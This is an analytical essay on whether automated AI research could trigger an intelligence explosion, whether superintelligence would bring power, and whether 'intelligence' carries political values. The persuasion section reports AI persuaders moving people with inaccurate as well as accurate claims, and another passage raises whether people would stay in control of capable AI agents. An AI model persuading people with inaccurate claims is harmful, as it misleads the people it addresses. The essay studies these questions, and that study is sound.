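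The second premise is the easiest to support. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person a working day, so those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. They say the estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Even two million would be far more than the few thousand researchers such companies employ. Most of the dispute is about premises 3, 4 and 5.

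### Ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate, and he thinks the claim that it would needs extraordinary evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and later catches take longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 this took 18 times as much research as it had in 1971. Thorstad expects AI systems that do research to have the same trouble,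 because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever is working on it.

People who expect an explosion can accept all of this and ask how fast the difficulty grows. Both sides can use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = θ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, or how much AI work a company gets out of a given set of chips. L is research effort and θ is a constant. λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. β describes how fast ideas get harder to find.

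With a fixed human staff, L stays the same, and any β above zero makes each doubling of A take longer than the last. But if AI does all the research, L grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with a multiple of A gives the equation for the loop:

dA/dt = θ·A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ > β and slows down if λ < β. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use for recent software progress.

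| β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 13% shorter | 1.3 months | 26 months |
| 1 | The same | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.25 | 19% longer | 21 months | 111 months |

At a β of 0.8, A becomes infinite after about 35 months, so the equation must stop applying before then. At a β of 1.25, there is no explosion, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in a little over nine years.

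Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. At a β of 0.8, a fixed human staff would take 74% longer for each doubling than for the last, yet the same β produces an explosion when AI supplies the effort. Difficulty rose more slowly in Thorstad's chip example. Hardware capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while the research needed rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. With λ = 1, that implies a β of about 0.2. Chip progress still did not explode, because better chips did not supply more research effort and companies had to hire people instead.

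Falling research productivity therefore does not by itself rule out an explosion. Thorstad would need to show that β exceeds λ in AI software, but he estimates neither. He can fairly answer that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion.

### Estimates of the returns

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill used the history of AI research to estimate the ratio λ/β, which must be above 1 for growth to accelerate. Their central estimates for three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the data for two of the three subfields are compatible with growth that slows down.

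Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling then takes 24% less time than the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times faster than today. But economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Setting λ to 1 while keeping its ratio to β the same delays the tenfold speed-up to about 23 months, a small change compared with the width of the intervals.

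Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may also be too high. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out gains from the later stages of training and from better tools around a model, which could make them too low. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published authors to estimate the number of researchers, which is a rough measure at best. They describe the data and assumptions in this debate as shakier than most people realise.

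Even a precise estimate would describe only the growth measured so far. An explosion requires high returns to last while A grows by many orders of magnitude, and Thorstad gives an example of how projecting past growth can fail. In 1960 a well-known model fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Ord (2026) takes the prospect of an explosion much more seriously than Thorstad does, but he also argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm that an explosion is under way nor rule it out.

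### Experiments, data and waiting

A loop can also stall because one step doesn't speed up. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the last tenth stayed as slow as before, the whole process would run only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow step is most likely to be running experiments, which takes scarce computing power. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no new chips, the loop could continue if the researchers could learn what they needed from fewer or smaller experiments. But if every promising idea needed a large test run, most of the researchers would be waiting for computing power.

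*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to investigate which is closer to the truth. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace chips well enough for an explosion to be possible. If it is below 1, chips become the limit, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

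Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest models also grew enormously, so the cost of a single experiment near that size rose faster than wages. When they counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

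Neither number deserves much weight. There were only 27 observations, and the authors, lacking better data, assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, which is a serious weakness in the version that finds a bottleneck.

The replies to the bottleneck objection depend on what counts as an experiment. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that better algorithms have always reduced the computing power an experiment needs, so the loop would increase the supply of experiments as well as of researchers. This argument holds if experiments on models of fixed ability remain informative. It fails if researchers must test ideas on models close to the current best, because better algorithms increase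 the effective size of those models as fast as they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found some support for the second view, in that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and test.

A bottleneck need not keep progress slow, though. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula that economists might use, with an elasticity of about 0.83. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster, which is still fast enough to fit a year's progress into 12 days.

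Data could also be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning, which relies on quick tests, has got around this problem in coding and mathematics. AI research also offers many such tests, but biology offers fewer. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing. Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project answer that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data today's AI needs and could shrink as AI learns more efficiently. This comparison shows that faster learning is possible, but not that AI research would soon discover how to achieve it.

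The last obstacle is the time it takes to go once round the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. He proves that growth cannot become infinite by a finite date unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough. The equation above leaves it out by treating improvement as continuous. Large training runs now take three months or more. If every generation doubled A and took at least three months, A could grow at most 16-fold a year, however many AI researchers were at work. Companies can improve a model in other ways between training runs, but Ord thinks these shorter loops would soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stayed the same. He thinks growth would probably accelerate for a while and then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate.

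### Where growth would level off

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, considers runaway self-improvement a fallacy. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026), he accepts that AI systems may improve themselves but says that almost every real process reaches a steady state. A programmer might cut a browser's page-loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth of a second, but no browser can load a page before the user asks for it.

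He is right that there must be a limit, and the people he criticises mostly agree. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes A will actually become infinite. But the browser in the example became 100 times faster before it came anywhere near its limit. We can't tell from the existence of a limit whether a process will level off after a twofold gain or a billionfold one.

Ord lists several places where an intelligence explosion might stop. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data are below that level. A weakness in the AI that began the explosion could also end it earlier. These limits could be very far apart, so an explosion might stop well short of the best intelligence that physics allows.

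The physical constraints Thorstad describes mostly concern hardware. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt that hardware can improve a millionfold, but an explosion in software would happen on existing chips. On software, Thorstad suggests that decades of work may have brought algorithms close to the best achievable performance. Recent progress gives little sign of this. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and that much of the fall came from software.

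But more efficiency may not bring proportionally more intelligence. Thorstad notes that the best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and hardly anyone would say that computers became that much more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains. Ord replies that the chess result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

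This answers the point about chess and Go but leaves a larger problem. In the growth equation, A measures how many AI researchers the chips can run, not how clever they are. Ord says the equation models a "labour explosion" and acknowledges that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence. He regards the equation as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But he thinks that AI with unlimited computing power might still be mediocre at work that no automatic test can judge. Premise 6 could therefore be false even if the loop ran to completion.

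### Gradual and sudden change

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff. They point out that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect automation to keep increasing gradually, with no "singular, discontinuous moment when recursive self-improvement is achieved". Their evidence is more about new ideas than research labour. The number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, yet most leading systems still use the transformer, a design that has dominated for most of a decade. They also cite a study of more than a billion citations which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers.

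Alexander and colleagues reply that their own model contains no discontinuities either, because exponential and even faster growth is continuous. They compare such growth to Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though every point on it is only a little higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

They are right about the mathematics. In the table above, all three rows start at the same pace and none jumps, and an observer with noisy data could hardly tell them apart for the first few doublings. Continuous progress and a gradual rise in automation are therefore consistent with both views. The two sides disagree about how many months will pass between AI that helps its developers and AI that is far beyond them. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about crowded fields is relevant to that number. If a million AI researchers all worked on variations of the same idea, λ would be low and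 growth would slow. Alexander and colleagues accept this as a possible risk, but neither side has measured the size of this effect among AI researchers.

### AI research in 2026

Google's statements in the autumn of 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. That same month, according to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), co-founder Sergey Brin said that development was accelerating and that Google was starting on the loop of self-improvement. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further in late November, telling the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the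 speed of their release.

Part of the conflict is over what the term means. In a note on the economics of self-improvement, METR (2026) observes that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that needs no people. Google's models clearly meet the first definition, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that they meet the last. The report is better evidence about speed because it covers the whole research process, whereas releasing four models in five weeks may show only that a company has changed how it packages its work. Progress may still have sped up after October.

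Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company went from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing and editing entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes more than 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and code output per person has risen eightfold. Chan and colleagues add that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that "recursive self-improvement is not inevitable" and had not yet arrived, in a passage quoted by the *Recursive R&D Atlas*.

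Code output has increased eightfold, but METR's October assessment of Anthropic put the company's overall rate of progress at only about twice what it had been. Thorstad's bottleneck argument predicts such a gap. If writing code is half of the work and becomes eight times faster while the other half stays the same, the work as a whole goes only 1.8 times faster.

METR has also tested directly whether AI can find improvements after the easy ones have been found. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements, averaging about 4% each, had produced a 33-fold speed-up. METR gave six AI models the resulting code and up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people to find a further speed-up of about 4%. The models made only small gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty,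 2026) compares such an agent to an apple-picking robot. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the farmer gets one quick harvest, and the robot then has little left to do until someone builds a taller one.

The evidence so far favours people who expect bottlenecks, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do the remaining work. If AI does 90% of a job instantly, the whole job gets at most ten times faster, and at 99% it gets at most a hundred times faster. So partial automation would bring modest gains early on whether or not an explosion was coming. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, but that newer systems are probably getting close. METR lists many ways an acceleration could stop early, does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and says it cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

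METR thinks the most uncertain quantity is how much a better model speeds up improvements in algorithms. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research, and most of those figures are available only inside the companies.

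## Is there a ceiling near human ability, and does intelligence bring power?

Even if an intelligence explosion occurs, the case that superintelligence would transform or endanger society needs two more premises: that AI can improve greatly on human performance, and that doing so would give it influence over the world. One could be true without the other. A machine that forecast elections no better than people do could still gain influence because it was cheap to run and never tired, while one that far outdid people at pure mathematics might gain none.

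### The elephant and the mouse

Davis challenged the link between intelligence and power in his review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had pointed out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over their surroundings. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also expected a superintelligent machine to compare to people as people do to mice. Davis asked whether the comparison might be more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have vastly larger brains than mice but do not control their lives.

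Evolution thus offers one case in which a better brain led to great power and many in which it didn't. MIRI answered that animals are a poor guide to machines, because engineers can copy a program, edit it, give it more memory and speed it up, and evolution could hardly have done the same to a brain. The absence of such minds in nature is therefore little evidence about what they could do. This is a fair answer to the elephant example, but it also weakens Bostrom's comparison of people with mice, since that is a comparison between animals too.

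MIRI also pointed out that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean power that doesn't depend on physical strength or a particular environment. Under that definition, more intelligence means more power. But someone still has to show that an AI with superb results in mathematics or software is intelligent in that sense.

### A million times faster

Davis remarked that running faster only saves time. Bostrom had argued that physics allows a mind at least a million times faster than a human brain, because light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. Such a mind would do more than a century of thinking in an hour, some 2,700 years' worth in a day, and about 250,000 years' worth in three months. In reply to Davis, MIRI compares this advantage to that of someone who travels a thousand years into the past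 with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and who could conceivably come to dominate the people there.

Physics permits a machine to think a million times faster than a human, but a real machine might fall far short of that, since a computer may need a vast number of switching operations to do the work of one neuron. It would also have to wait for experiments and the equipment they need, as MIRI concedes. Suppose a discovery takes 20 years of thinking and five years of construction. At a million times human speed, the thinking takes about ten and a half minutes, but the construction still takes five years, so the whole project is only five times faster.

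Davis's remark leaves out competition, though. Someone who can wait ten years for a proof loses little by using a slow machine, but a trader or a general cannot wait, because the other side acts in the meantime. Speed therefore matters most for an AI that competes directly with people, and least for one whose work depends on slow physical processes, such as concrete setting.

### Tools, institutions and chance

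In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the debate should focus on power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. People have gained power through tools and institutions. A modern engineer has much the same brain as an ancient farmer but can do far more. On this view, AI further increases human power and stays mainly under the control of people and organisations. They expect the economic and social transformation to take decades, because companies first have to turn new methods into products, and people and institutions then have to adopt them.

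The history shows that power takes more than intelligence, but not who will hold the power that AI adds. An AI agent can use tools too, and could in principle hire people and work through institutions. The dispute is over whether people would stay in control of a system that did all this better than they could. Earlier technologies are an uncertain guide because none of them could act on its own initiative.

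The essay also argues that there is often little room above human performance. Chess is unusual, on this argument, because people play it so far below the best possible standard. In many other tasks most of the remaining error comes from chance, and people are already close to the limit. For forecasting, a little algebra makes the idea exact. Suppose an event has a true chance p and a forecaster gives it a probability q. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the average score is:

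expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from chance and the second from the forecaster's error. If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and one who says 60% averages 0.22, so even a superintelligence could improve on the second forecaster by only 0.01.

However, what counts as chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half of the events given a 70% chance are really 95% likely and the other half 45% likely. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart would score about 0.15 on average, well below the supposed floor. Good human forecasters may therefore be close to the limit for the information they use but far from the limit for someone who could find out more.

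The AI Futures Project accepts that chance sets some limit but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". It argues that there is no single human level, since the best person in a city of a million will usually beat the best in a village of a hundred. The best performance also keeps improving. In 1980 an observer might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with statistical tools then did better still. Human evolution also did not select for accurate probabilistic forecasting.

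This is a good reason not to assume that the limit is at the human level, but it isn't evidence that the limit is far higher. People could be close to the limit in forecasting elections because elections are noisy. The AI Futures writers concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room for improvement in it.

One of those writers, Scott Alexander, has tried to quantify it in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He uses a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He estimates ceilings for AI of 56, 65 and 85 from three rough analogies, one of them with the progress of chess programs since they first beat the world champion. In his example, a market of skilled forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen. AIs at the three ceilings would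 on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%.

On the other side, a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sport and 6% on film takings. Alexander objects that sports leagues deliberately make matches hard to predict, for example with salary caps. He is about 70% confident that AI will go far beyond the best people, though he admits that his figures are partly guesswork. If they are right, such an AI would be very useful to a hedge fund but would still often be wrong about the future.

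### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions, quoted by the AI Futures Project, to help test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. The first is that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They say this applies "particularly" to teams of humans, and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

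Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run a close test of the forecasting prediction. In the spring of 2026, 173 AI bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers a new contest held a few months later and gives the scores for every season. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

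| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Wilson gives it a p-value of 0.935, which implies that the data fit a tie or a true lead of up to about six points for either team, but not a 20-point gap like the one in 2025.

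These contests test the prediction well because the humans were professionals working as a team, although the questions went beyond geopolitics and included how many cars Tesla would deliver. The bots have matched the humans but not outperformed them, so the prediction has held so far. A ceiling at human level would produce scores like these, which rose quickly and then stayed near zero, but two seasons are too few to tell a ceiling from a brief pause.

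AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete as individuals on about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot leading in August with 661 points to the best human's 621. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written that language models could not compete with the best people. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the cup as evidence that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. This counts against the prediction for skilled individuals, but luck matters a lot over only fifty questions,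 and the bots did not have to beat a team.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched elite forecasters on this rival benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that an AI that starts from market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting. Good Judgment sells the services of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection has some support. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had been given, and that none of them reliably beat it. The superforecasters' combined forecast was one of the two that came closest.

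This makes a ceiling harder to identify, because a system that relies on prices set by people might level off near human performance by copying them, even if the randomness of events left room for much better forecasts. A plateau would be convincing evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view only if it also appeared among AIs that had no human forecasts to copy.

Alexander points out that researchers don't yet know how far AI's success on traditional questions extends to other kinds. Conditional questions are one such kind, for example how a Democratic victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. These matter more for power than traditional questions do, because anyone choosing between actions has to predict what each would lead to. An AI could be excellent at predicting who will win an election but unable to help a candidate work out how to win it.

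### Debaters, canvassers and a pound

AI has clearly beaten skilled people at persuasion, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

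| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching cut the debaters' deficit from 6.0 points to 4.1, with each figure measured against the AI in the same study. The AI normally sent 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

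Speed let the AI fit more claims into the limited attention people give a short chat. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against 12 when it had to write at human speed. People were about as likely to be moved by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones. The result also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the AI showed no sign of greater rhetorical skill than the best people once it lost its advantage in volume. Human debaters may be close to the limit of how persuasive a given number of words can be, but still far less persuasive than an AI can be in the same amount of time.

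In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues have refuted the general idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion by text, but they haven't quite tested the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Changing an opinion is not an act. A donation does leave the giver poorer, but someone who cares about children might not regard it as against their interest, and no one could lose more than a pound. The persuaders also worked alone, and a team with a stock of prepared replies might have come closer to matching the AI's volume. A stricter test would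 ask people to hand over something they badly wanted to keep, for a purpose they didn't share. No ethics committee is likely to approve that with large sums, so the best evidence may come from fraud cases.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become undetectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

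Persuasive skill alone does not bring power. The AI also has to reach people and hold their attention, and most people are not paid to listen for 14 minutes, the median length of the policy conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the gains could go to whoever has the best access to persuasive AI, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. In both cases, the AI's ability would increase some people's power over others without necessarily giving the AI any.

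### Fast progress, slow institutions

The normal technology view now leaves more room for rapid progress in AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expected jobs to change radically and hoped for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI.

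Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, went further in November. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but say that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want to ask how testing could become faster. In their view, people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle never reach that question, and neither do people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

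In this form, the view could hold even if bots far outperformed human forecasters. It could also hold if superintelligence as Bostrom defines it arrived. This is a notable change from 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". But the revised view is also narrower, because its "unless and until" clause sets aside the case that the AI Futures Project considers most important, a self-improvement loop within the next decade. Until such a loop begins, the two groups might expect many of the same things, so evidence from those years would do little to show which group is right.

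As evidence of bottlenecks, Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cited a hospital tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The AI Futures writers reply that cautious institutions don't determine how fast AI is adopted, because individuals can bypass them. In one survey, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. The writers think that adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces will matter most, and that a superintelligence could help its owners overcome other obstacles by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

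The survey is strong evidence of adoption but weaker evidence of effects, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still works at the pace of the hospital. The claim about red tape assumes that superintelligence would have political power, which the argument is meant to establish. The persuasion experiments make that assumption more plausible than it was in 2025, but officials also hear from colleagues, lawyers and opponents, and have months to change their minds.

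### Signs that a bottleneck is giving way

Evidence that bottlenecks were weakening would have to come from AI's practical effects, such as changes in how people spend their working time. Better benchmark scores and more mathematical proofs would not show it, because Kapoor and colleagues already expect rapid progress of that kind. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. If that share rose to a third within a couple of years, and output rose with it, "slow" would no longer describe adoption well.

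Medicine offers a harder test because it can separate obstacles that AI overcomes from obstacles that people decide to remove. Kapoor and colleagues hope that institutions will adapt, and shorter trials after regulators reformed the rules would fit that hope. They would find it much harder to explain a several-fold rise in the number of proven new treatments under unchanged rules, or one country after another rewriting its rules within months of each new model because the model had argued so persuasively for the change.

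Money would be a cruder measure. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Multiplying the money by the same factor again would have brought in more than $100 billion. The founder didn't expect that, because the AI had already taken the easiest mispriced bets and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. If AI-run businesses kept growing at that rate in trades that need premises, permits and staff, it would be much harder to argue that institutions limit how fast intelligence brings power.

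## Does the concept of superintelligence carry political values?

Some critics object to the concept of superintelligence itself. They argue that calling someone intelligent is praise as well as description, and that for centuries people in power used the idea of intelligence to justify ranking others below them. If so, a forecast that machines will outrank everyone may carry over some of that thinking, even if the forecaster has no political or commercial motive.

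### Concepts that describe and judge

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. If we call a prison guard cruel, for example, we say that the guard makes people suffer and condemn the guard for it. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that intelligence is a thick concept, like health and well-being. Someone who memorises every bus timetable in Europe has done something difficult, but whether we call it intelligent depends partly on what we think is worth doing.

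They argue that definitions of AGI also raise the value question of what technology is worth building. They don't regard this as a flaw, but they object when people present such choices as purely technical. They sort existing definitions by nine choices, and several of their examples come from *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework that grades systems by performance and generality.

| Choice | Example | Assumption that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find |
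| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic value | OpenAI's charter counts "economically valuable work" | Other work matters less |
| Physical tasks | *Levels of AGI* leaves them out | Mental work matters more than physical work |
| Process or outcome | *Levels of AGI* counts results, while other accounts require consciousness or childlike learning | Results are "useful", without saying to whom |
| Generality | Most accounts of AGI require it, while Bostrom leaves open what mix of abilities is needed | A good mind is good at everything, although people vary |
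| Individual or group | Most benchmarks test one model alone, while Bostrom also considers humanity's combined ability | Intelligence belongs to individuals |
| Goals | Legg and Hutter measure success at whatever goals an agent has | Judging which goals are worthwhile is not part of intelligence |
| Measurability | *Levels of AGI* rejects criteria that nobody can measure | Common standards are neutral, although they help large institutions automate decisions |
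| Selection of tasks | Two AI researchers wrote in 2023 that language models already had the most important parts of AGI | Translation and coding matter more than arithmetic and accuracy, where those models were weak |
| Borrowing from human tests | Some researchers look for g in machines | The abilities that human tests reward are the ones that count |

Some of these assumptions are stated, while others have to be inferred. OpenAI openly states what it values. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly went further, defining AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems generate more than $100 billion in profit, without mentioning any ability (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025, *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*). *Levels of AGI*, however, gives no reason for leaving out physical tasks, so the claim that it ranks mental work above physical work is an inference. Physical tasks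 may have been left out simply because there were no robots to test.

The assumption about goals matters most for superintelligence. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which is brilliant at it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that intelligence could instead include the ability to see that a goal is worthless, which would make the paperclip machine rather stupid. The machine would be no less dangerous, so redefining the word does not answer Bostrom's warning. The definition matters more for what engineers try to build, because those who define intelligence as skill at reaching given goals have little reason to work on machines that can question those goals.

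*Levels of AGI* aims to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best language for one of these purposes may not be the best for another, and that anyone who designs a scale for assessing risk must first decide which risks matter. They cite similar criticism of the scale for self-driving cars that inspired the framework. That scale was meant to simplify communication, but critics found that it also promoted automation as the only future for transport.

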